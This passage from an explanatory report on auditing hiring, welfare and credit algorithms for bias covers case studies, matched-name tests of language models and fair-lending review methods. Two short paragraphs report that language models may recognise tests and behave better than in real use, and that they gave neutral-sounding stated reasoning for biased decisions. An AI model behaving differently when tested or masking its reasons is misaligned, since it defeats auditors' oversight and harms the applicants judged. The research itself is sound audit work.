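Something similar probably happened at pymetrics. A 29-point shortfall on 26% of Black applications would by itself produce an overall gap of about 7.5 points, but the pooled gap between white and Black applicants was only 5.8 points. So at the remaining positions, Black applicants probably either did slightly better than white applicants or applied more often to jobs where the model recommended more people. Only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

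Even grouping the positions by type of work hid most of the adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

The bank with the credit-card model could split its approval table by product, sales channel or month to look for hidden gaps of this kind.

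Sex alone made little difference. After the correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35%. Both figures are higher than the 26% for all Black applicants, though part of the increase may be an artefact, because splitting people into more groups tends to raise the top selection rate, with which all other groups are compared.

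### Missing race and other weak points

Race was missing for 60% of applicants because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it, and applicants can decline to answer. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because they missed affected people at the flagged positions and could not test positions where too few applicants had reported their race. Their argument is convincing for the number of people affected but less so for the 10.6%, which could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't, or if the untested positions differ from the tested ones.

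The researchers also applied an American standard to a global applicant pool. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, over half listed no country at all, and the most common city was London. US law may not apply to some of the flagged positions.

Nobody knows why the gaps arose. The models never received applicants' names, races or résumés. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures tolerance for risk by having players pop balloons, and Bana repeated a friend's remark that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line. Bana also suspects that the models learned from workforces that weren't very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation. Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*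 (2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

### Why an earlier audit passed the same vendor

Five years earlier, pymetrics had passed an outside audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit, in which a team from Northeastern University examined the company's code in summer 2020. The company funded the work through a grant to the university and paid in full before it saw the findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics but, according to the paper, they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

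The auditors inspected the files for seven completed models and had the full data for one. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also acted as a dishonest client by feeding in manipulated training data, but could not get a biased model past the checks. However, they found that the software let a data scientist upload a model without running the bias test. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist's review, which the auditors considered reasonable.

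The findings of the audit by Wilson and colleagues don't contradict the later ones. The audit checked whether the company tested its models before release in the way it said it did. That test used a reference sample, typically of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group, whereas Bommasani and colleagues looked at the people who actually applied for each job.

Applicants for a job can differ from the people in the reference sample. Suppose a model recommends 50% of the white players and 42% of the Black players in the sample. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.84, and the company releases the model. If the model then recommends 51% of the white applicants and 39% of the Black applicants for the real job, the ratio falls to 0.76, even though nobody has made a coding error or broken a rule. The auditors raised this possibility, noting that the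 reference sample came from whichever jobs pymetrics had handled before and included only players who had volunteered their race.

The company said that it retested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed, but the auditors did not check this because it was outside their contract. The later records suggest that the retesting missed some failing models or caught them late. An employer that read "passed an independent audit" in 2021 could easily have assumed that the auditors had checked the results for real applicants.

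### Following one applicant across employers

Decision records also let researchers follow the same person across several employers, which no employer's own audit can do. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so someone who applies again in that period is not reassessed. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company. An applicant to two companies that use the same model could get the same score from both.

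Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently had the average rejection rate of 42%, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, around 20 people, were not recommended for any.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers' shared dependence on one vendor. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms and the rejections looked independent. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the economists designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak one may be rejected by ten firms that decide independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

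The simulation is more informative. Pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants on 495 models, and each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants choosing among plausibly related jobs would need to apply to about 25 to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### A public employment agency, stage by stage

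A hiring model is usually one step among several, and a gap between groups can arise at any of them. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, which finds candidates for employers by searching a commercial platform called TalentClue. The records run from September 2017 to September 2022 and cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy.

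| Stage | What happens | What the agency can't review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Whether its requirements are discriminatory, since no procedure exists for checking them |
| 2 | The agency assigns one analyst | How that analyst's decisions compare with others' |
| 3 | The analyst chooses filters and keywords | Which keywords the analyst chose |
| 4 | The analyst searches TalentClue | How the platform matches and ranks people, and which filters the analyst used |
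| 5 | TalentClue returns profiles | Who was left out |
| 6 | The analyst draws up a shortlist | The reasons for including or excluding anyone |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | Most of what happens after the handover |

The fourth stage is the most worrying because TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency doesn't record whether they do. An analyst could exclude every woman from a search without leaving a trace in the data.

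Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. A summary with only those two figures would not suggest bias against women.

The earlier stages look different. At the matching stage, the agency paired women with vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than for men. The average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors, so their choice of sector doesn't fully explain the gap. At the shortlisting stage, there was no gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates for vacancies paying under €15,000. For those paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, a ratio of women's rate to men's of 0.79. The ratio was 0.83 for vacancies paying above €24,000, 0.76 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time jobs. In real estate and architecture, women were 27% of the matched candidates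 but only 15% of those shortlisted.

The gap between women and men was wider among candidates aged 46 to 55, of whom analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. Nobody over 55 appeared in the data, although people over 55 make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, employers or analysts may have screened them out, or someone may have deleted their records while cleaning the data. Deleting the records would not have harmed the candidates, but a reviewer can't tell whether that is what happened.

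Non-binary candidates had the lowest ratio, 0.30, but this comes from 285 entries, of which about ten led to a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell treats it as indicative only. Each entry pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so the 285 entries could represent far fewer people. This also affects the other significance tests, which treat entries as independent even though one candidate may account for many of them.

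The shortlisting gap between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink any gap measured in points. But if there were about as many men as women, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher also improved, from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9, and an auditor would have flagged the agency in 2017 but passed it in 2022. Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations need continuous monitoring. The evidence supports that, though the author comes from Eticas, a firm that does this kind of work.

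The records had no information on candidates' skills or experience, which makes the main finding harder to interpret. Analysts shortlisted people with higher education about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many of the vacancies were entry-level. Several of the higher education categories were around 60% women, so some of the gap between men and women could be a penalty for overqualification. That might still count as indirect discrimination, but it would need a different remedy. The paper's totals are also not quite consistent. It reports that 24% of records lack gender, but it counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together make up nearly the whole dataset.

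### Predicting cost instead of illness

Reviewers can sometimes find the cause of a disparity if the records include an outcome other than the one the model predicts. The classic example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. They had the scores, medical records and costs of nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital.

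The model was built to predict patients' future health care costs. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. A reviewer who compared predicted with actual costs would have passed it. The researchers instead compared the scores with the patients' health. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

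The hospital wanted to find its sickest patients, but the vendor's model predicted cost as a proxy for sickness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, in part because Black patients had less access to care, so the model ranked them as lower risk. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the vendor on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score fell by 84%.

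Arrest data has the same problem of biased outcomes, but here the researchers had a second, better measure to check against. Reviewers of hiring models seldom have one. The pymetrics models learned to recognise people who resemble current employees. That resemblance is also a stand-in, in this case for job performance, and neither team that studied the models had data on how well the recommended candidates later did the job.

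### A correction that reversed in use

Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to build a fair model. The city developed a system called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications an investigator should look at. A flagged applicant might have to hand over bank statements or accept a home visit. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project. For that report, the city disclosed its code and ran the journalists' tests on its confidential data.

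The model used 15 features, none of them sex, nationality or ethnic background, and the city trained it on past investigations. Before using it on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. These are the first model's results by citizenship:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
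| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The criteria conflict, as they must when base rates differ, and on the last one the model looks biased against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second row, the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. That choice is defensible, but it holds the city to a less demanding standard than the third row would. Only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these figures needed no investigation, compared with 53% of the Dutch. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant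 who needed none.

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, but the gap for parents, which the city had not tried to correct, grew. The City of Amsterdam wrote in its public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

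Then the city used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than staff at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved it that November.

Lighthouse Reports can explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas staff flagged about 7% of welfare recipients under the old process, so the model flagged far too many people. Raising its threshold could have fixed that. The reversal might have occurred because the applicants had changed since the test period, or because the correction fitted the test data too closely. The three-month pilot may also have been too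 short to distinguish a real reversal from chance in the smaller groups. The city's records also have problems, since it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran the analysis.

The city did what guidance tells reviewers to do. It chose a criterion, tested before launch, corrected the gap it found and tested again. Even so, the new disparities showed up only in the pilot, and the city found them because it had kept checking.

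### What records leave out

None of the four hiring and welfare studies could settle whether a disparity was justified. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics's games predict job performance, or whether another model would have chosen equally good workers with a smaller gap. Wilson and colleagues had agreed not to examine whether the games predict performance. Pymetrics did show them a confidential presentation of its validation studies, which they urged it to publish. A flagged position could therefore involve a test as poorly supported as Duke Power's, or one that an employer could defend in court.

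Employers could learn more by experiment. Bana recommends regularly letting a random subset of applicants through screening, whatever their scores, and seeing how they fare. Amsterdam did something similar in its trial run by having staff recheck flagged cases, but the city admitted that its staff applied the label "worth investigating" subjectively.

Records from a model also provide little evidence of whether people would fare better without it. Bommasani and colleagues mention that, in the experiment with fictitious applicants, distinctively Black names faced discrimination in about 7% of positions. Although this is close to 10.6%, the two studies measured different things in different jobs. Amsterdam could at first compare its model directly with its staff, and found that the staff were biased too, wrongly investigating women more often than men. It could no longer make this comparison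 during the pilot, when the model replaced the old process entirely.

Finally, a reviewer often can't tell which part of a process caused a gap. In Barcelona it could have been the mix of candidates, the platform's matching or the analysts' choices, and the agency hadn't kept the records needed to tell them apart. People who never applied, or whom an early filter removed, may not be in the data. A reviewer also can't learn from past decisions alone how a model would have treated the same applicant under a different name.

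## What tests with matched inputs show about language models

A reviewer who can query a model can run a matched-input test by sending it inputs that are identical except for a signal of a protected attribute, such as a name, a pronoun or an explicit statement of the attribute, and comparing the answers. This can show how the model would have treated the same applicant under a different name. Economists tested employers in the same way with 83,000 fictitious job applications, and distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

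Reviewers of large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have no better option than testing with matched inputs. An employer can start screening résumés with a model as soon as it has written the instructions, without training the model on past hires, so there may be no decision records yet. Outside researchers would rarely get those records, but they can usually pay to query the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls this black-box access, because the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but not the inner workings, and argues that auditors need at least this much. It lets them test a model before anyone relies on it, and any difference they find clearly comes from the model.

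### Designing the test

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built a test from the applications of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They got the résumés and interview recordings through a public records request and transcribed the recordings. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups.

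The names have to signal the group clearly, and it helps to check that they do. Gaebler and colleagues trained a statistical model on names from North Carolina's voter file and kept the 20 full names that most strongly predicted each group. When they asked the language models to state each applicant's race and sex, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. Reviewers also need more than two or three names per group, or they can't tell whether a model is reacting to the group or to those particular names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names per group, and gives men and women of the same racial group the same surname so that a gap between them can't come from the surname.

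The rest of the application must stay the same when the name changes, and nothing in it can contradict the new name. Some colleges signal race or sex, so the team replaced every applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. They also removed remarks about being a mother or having a husband.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same résumé can get different answers. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for a borderline résumé 60% of the time, whatever the name. Two runs with different names will then give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the name has no effect. Reviewers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, or they can repeat each input many times and average the answers.

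Some reviewers also test a version of the input with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that one model, Gemini-fast, scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a male or female name than when it had no name. Comparing only the male and female versions could have missed this.

### Estimating the gap and its uncertainty

For numerical ratings, the reviewer subtracts one version's rating from the other's for each résumé and averages the differences. With *n* résumés, the uncertainty is

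$$\text{standard error}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences. Suppose 400 résumés score 0.05 points higher on average under women's names, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.025, so the gap is just large enough to be significant. If the reviewer had instead compared 400 women with 400 different men, whose ratings varied by a full point, the standard error would have been 0.071 and the gap would have looked like chance. Pairing removes the variation in applicants' quality.

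For yes-or-no answers, only the pairs with different answers are informative. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants to each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. McNemar's test compares the two counts, *b* and *c*:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{509^2}{1396}\approx 186$$

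A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The gap is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. Changing the name did not change the answer in 94% of the pairs.

Inputs that share a résumé, a job posting or a name aren't independent, and treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each posting, so they also estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole postings at random from their sample and recalculating the gap. This didn't change which models had clear gaps.

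### Two tests from 2024 with opposite results

Gaebler and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rate each application from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. Mistral's models had smaller racial gaps. The pattern persisted each time the team varied the test on GPT-3.5, whether by rewording the instructions, removing the interviews, telling the model to follow EEOC guidance, or replacing the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

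Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found nearly the opposite. They tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each description. With three models and nine occupations, they had 27 tests for race and 27 for sex:

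| Comparison | First group significantly ahead | Second group significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% of tests | 8.6% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White male and Black male names | 100% | 0% |
| White male and White female names | 18.5% | 25.9% |

The 85.1% is a share of tests, so it doesn't measure how large the gaps were. It also depends heavily on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the US population. When they repeated the test with equally common names, Black names were ahead in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. Neither choice is obviously right, because real White applicants tend to have more common names, but a reviewer who wants to separate the effect of race from that of familiarity needs equally common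 names.

Name frequency probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies, but they differed in other ways too. Gaebler and colleagues tested chat models, which are trained further to give acceptable answers, and they suspect that this training can introduce biases of its own. Their models rated each applicant separately, whereas Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models in effect ranked applicants against each other. The jobs may also matter, since secondary school teaching was one of only two occupations in which Wilson and Caliskan found any preference for Black names. Neither study isolated these differences, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

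### Tests of newer models

Developers also test their own models this way. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a language model to write 70 short scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, and varied the race and sex of the person in them. They found that instructing a model not to discriminate substantially reduced discrimination in its decisions.

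Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that warning models against bias did not reliably prevent it. The models they tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which is made by Anthropic, where Marks works. With simple instructions that included the warning, the models treated the groups nearly equally. The researchers then kept the warning but added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

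A gap of 12 points can fail the four-fifths rule. If a model selects 50% of one group for interviews and 38% of an otherwise identical group, the impact ratio is 0.76, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. At a selective employer, a gap of only 2 points, between rates of 10% and 8%, would put the ratio exactly at the threshold.

Reading a model's stated reasoning did not expose the bias, because the models gave neutral-sounding justifications for unequal decisions. Removing names wasn't enough either, because the gaps also appeared when anonymous résumés mentioned an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, instead of Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations. They located the patterns of activity that differ between, for example, Black and White candidates, and set them to the midpoint between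 the two groups, which usually reduced the gaps to under one percentage point. But this method requires access to the model's internals, which employers who rent a commercial model don't have.

Gao and colleagues tested models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. These are the gaps in the share of applicants accepted, in percentage points, for five of the models:

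| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

After a correction for testing many models, the gaps smaller than 0.4 points could be due to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White or male applicants. The largest gaps in the other direction came from a small Llama model, which favoured Black applicants by 3.0 points, and Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured women by 5.8 points.

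Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between the models of 2023 and later ones, but only one of their models dates from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues generally found gaps in favour of women and minority applicants in other models from that year, including Claude 2, and in a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 itself. There is much better evidence that recent chat models seldom favour White or male applicants in yes-or-no screening than that 2023 models usually did. A gap in favour of Black applicants or women is still a problem for an employer, since Title VII protects everyone from discrimination by race or sex.

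Which group a model favors can also depend on what it is asked to produce. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, whether the instructions described a regular recruiter or a senior expert. But the men's and women's résumés differed in adjectives as well as names, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

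To separate the two effects, the researchers swapped the wording between men and women on 300 résumés and tested four of the models. The masculine wording raised the estimate with every model and under both sets of instructions. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models under the regular recruiter's instructions, but for only one under the senior expert's. A reviewer who had changed the name and the wording together would have attributed the whole gap to the name. An employer that uses a model to screen applicants and suggest their pay needs a separate test for each use.

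### Auditing one decision at a time

These tests give an average gap, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes testing every real decision. The software changes the applicant's protected attributes, and any close stand-ins for them, to those of the advantaged group. It leaves the qualifications alone and has the model score the applicant again. The shift is

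$$\Delta = s(\text{original}) - s(\text{changed})$$

where *s* is the model's score. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, the software flags the decision for a human reviewer, with the largest shifts first. One woman in the test data scored 28.1 and was rejected, but she scored 66.3 after the change and would have advanced. The software also lists the attributes responsible, but it estimates their effects with a simpler model. In this case, they add up to only 21.5 of the 38 points.

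Barach tested the method on simple statistical models rather than language models. One of them used US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for being hired. About 0.9% of the 14,653 decisions were rejections that would have become acceptances. This table shows how many decisions a person would have to review to find a given share of them:

| Share of these rejections found | Reviewing the largest shifts first | Reviewing the disadvantaged group first |
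|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% of decisions | 32% |
| 80% | 34% | 57% |
| 90% | 54% | 64% |

The saving is very large for the first half and modest after that. But the software already identifies which rejections changed, so a reviewer could more simply find all of them by looking at only those 0.9%. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the method would find discrimination that it had not already defined as a changed decision.

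A company could also send a case to a human reviewer only when the shift exceeds a set threshold. If the threshold is too low, reviewers get too many cases, and if it is too high, they miss people the model has harmed. Barach reports that a threshold tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another, but gives no figures or explanation. A likely reason is that typical shifts differ between models and populations. The average shift was −8.0 points for women in the census data but −1.2 for Black defendants in the COMPAS data. A five-point threshold might send many of the women's cases to a reviewer and hardly any of the defendants'. Each company would have to set its threshold using a sample of its own decisions.

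With a language model, someone would also have to rewrite the names, pronouns and other clues in every résumé. Each version would need several runs, because chance alone can change a borderline answer.

### How an audit expires

An employer that rents a language model doesn't control when the provider changes it. A bias audit under Local Law 144 stays valid for a year, but *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) argues that an audit of a rented model can expire whenever the model changes.

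In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide how much to invest in a start-up whose founder's name and university varied. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available on the platform used for the test. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. Facchini sent it identical prompts and got a different pattern of results. The advantage for graduates of elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names over White American ones disappeared. When Facchini repeated the test again five weeks later, most of the effects changed much less.

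This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the model changed while keeping the same name. The nine measured effects differed significantly between the two years when tested together. But the study used only 36 names, and no single effect differed significantly once the analysis accounted for that. The 2025 responses also lack a record of which model produced them.

Bias can change more obviously when a developer replaces a model. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the gap grew to 33 points with its successor. But among founders who received funding, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

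Providers often give little warning before they replace or retire a model. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before they retire a standard model, but each gave three months for a model in the study. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name kept working, and Google announced the change in a list of changes on its website. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

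To keep an audit useful, an employer would need to request a fixed version of the model and record which version answered each request. It would also have to save the exact instructions and settings, so that it could repeat the test and attribute any difference to the model. Facchini recommends repeating the test whenever the provider announces a retirement or redirection, or when the technical identifier in the responses changes. GPT-4.1 was a fixed version too, so occasional repeats without any announcement also seem wise. Employers can avoid most of the problem by running a downloadable model on their own computers, where it changes only when they change it.

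Some findings persisted from one generation of models to the next. The advantage for elite universities and a smaller advantage for women appeared in all 16 runs across five providers. Testing several generations of a provider's models can therefore show which biases are likely to persist, though their size may change.

### What a matched-input test can miss

A name also conveys education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues note. If a model gives lower scores to applicants with distinctively Black names, the cause may be race, the social class the model associates with the names, or the names' rarity. The applicants are worse off in each case, but a reviewer can't assume that the gap measures the effect of race alone.

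A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. The résumés in some of these studies are easy to spot as artificial. Nearly all of those that Keita and colleagues used name employers only as "Company Name". Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps in more realistic settings. The models may have recognised the simpler tests, but Karvonen and Marks didn't check this, and the added details might have changed the decisions for other reasons. Reviewers can reduce the risk by using real applications and the employer's actual instructions.

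A model can get a perfect result on a matched-input test and still select real applicants at very unequal rates. Suppose a model ignores names and recommends everyone who has done an internship. If 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have done one, the test shows no gap, but the impact ratio is 0.67.

When Gaebler and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the real applications and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a recommendation, it recommended White applicants more often than Black ones, although it had favoured Black names in the matched test. Removing names and pronouns barely changed the impact ratios. The team could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what remained, such as their previous jobs and the way they spoke.

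If the bank's credit-card model never receives names, a test that changed only names would also find nothing wrong with it, despite the gap in its approval rates.

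## What compliance staff, ethics staff and auditors say about their work

A bank's compliance staff would look for that gap by examining the model's inputs and comparing approval rates across groups. Outsiders rarely see this work, and the fullest account of it comes from interviews by Black and colleagues with people at dozens of organisations. The interviewees largely agree on the steps of a review but differ widely on how to carry them out.

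### From the risk rating to the disparate impact test

The review begins with the risk rating. The credit-card model decides who gets a card, so it would go into the top category.

Reviewers then judge whether each of the model's input variables has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and use statistics to check whether any is so closely correlated with a protected attribute that it could act as a stand-in. Lenders use these checks to classify variables as red, yellow or green. A green variable has a clear and defensible link to credit, while a yellow one needs further analysis. Payment history would probably be green, and a ZIP code yellow or red.

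Checking variables one at a time can miss harmless-looking inputs that together reveal race. Gaebler and colleagues could predict applicants' race from job applications even without names. Testing outcomes as well can catch this problem. For the riskiest models, fair lending teams calculate figures such as the impact ratio, the standardized mean difference and the marginal effect, which is the gap between two groups' approval rates in percentage points. For the credit-card model, the marginal effect is 15 points.

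One engineer told Black and colleagues that bias tests mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other attributes. Firms were "not very interested" in testing the rest because they believed regulators were satisfied.

### Two ways to search for an alternative

If the disparity is large enough to concern the team, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that one often exists because there are usually many equally accurate ways to choose among applicants, and some have a larger disparate impact than others. Suppose a bank can approve 50 of 100 borderline applicants. One model approves 40 white and 10 Black applicants, and another approves 30 and 20. If the same number of approved applicants would default under either model, the bank has no financial reason to prefer the first.

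Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said their main method was drop-one analysis. The team removes one input, retrains the model, and measures its performance and disparity. Then the team puts the input back and removes the next one.

A common measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the credit-card model, with white applicants' approval rate held at 60%, the results might look like this:

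| Input removed | AUC | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 45% | 0.75 |
| Existing debt | 0.762 | 47% | 0.78 |
| Number of recent credit applications | 0.799 | 45% | 0.75 |
| Time at current address | 0.796 | 48% | 0.80 |

The bank would probably drop time at current address, which costs little accuracy and closes a fifth of the gap.

Drop-one analysis, which removes one input at a time, is easy to explain to an examiner, and the modellers never need data on race. But it gives only 50 alternatives to a model with 50 inputs, while removing two at a time would give 1,225. One engineer called the method "old school" and said it no longer works. A likely reason is that a complex model can recover much of the lost information from other inputs. For example, if people who moved recently also tend to have newer bank accounts, removing the address variable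 may change very little.

A few interviewees described teams that train thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, keep those whose performance is within 1–2% of the original, and choose the one with the smallest disparity between groups. One engineer's team used demographic data only to measure disparity in models it had already trained. The firm's legal and compliance staff were happy with "that level of arm's length."

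If a bank tests thousands of models and picks the one that looks fairest, that model's small gap between groups in the test data is partly due to chance. The bank should check the model on applicants it didn't use in the search. Amsterdam's welfare model also looked much fairer on test data than in its pilot.

The search also has no natural end, because there is always another model to try. The engineer's firm set a budget, trained as many models as the money allowed, and treated this as enough to show that it "could not have done any better." *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a more principled rule, under which a firm keeps training models as long as the likely reduction in disparity justifies continuing. If the first 1,000 models raise the best impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.81 and the next 1,000 raise it only to 0.812, the firm has a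 good case for stopping. But it has learned only about the kinds of model it tried. A bank that never tried applicants' rent payments as an input wouldn't know whether they would have helped.

Reviewers also have to track more than one disparity. One engineer described working with a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups, where it is hard to reduce every disparity at once. For example, a model that approves more Black applicants might approve fewer older women.

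### How much accuracy a bank will give up

Fair lending teams and modellers argue most about what counts as an acceptable alternative model. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three thresholds that recur among lenders, though few apply them rigidly. The alternative may have to perform within one or two percentage points of the original model, within the original's margin of error, or only better than an earlier version.

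Suppose the credit-card model's AUC of 0.800 has a margin of error of 0.006, and the model it replaced had an AUC of 0.760. A large search produces three candidates:

| Candidate | AUC | Impact ratio | Within two points | Within the margin of error | Better than the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.796 | 0.77 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.782 | 0.82 | yes | no | yes |
| C | 0.770 | 0.88 | no | no | yes |

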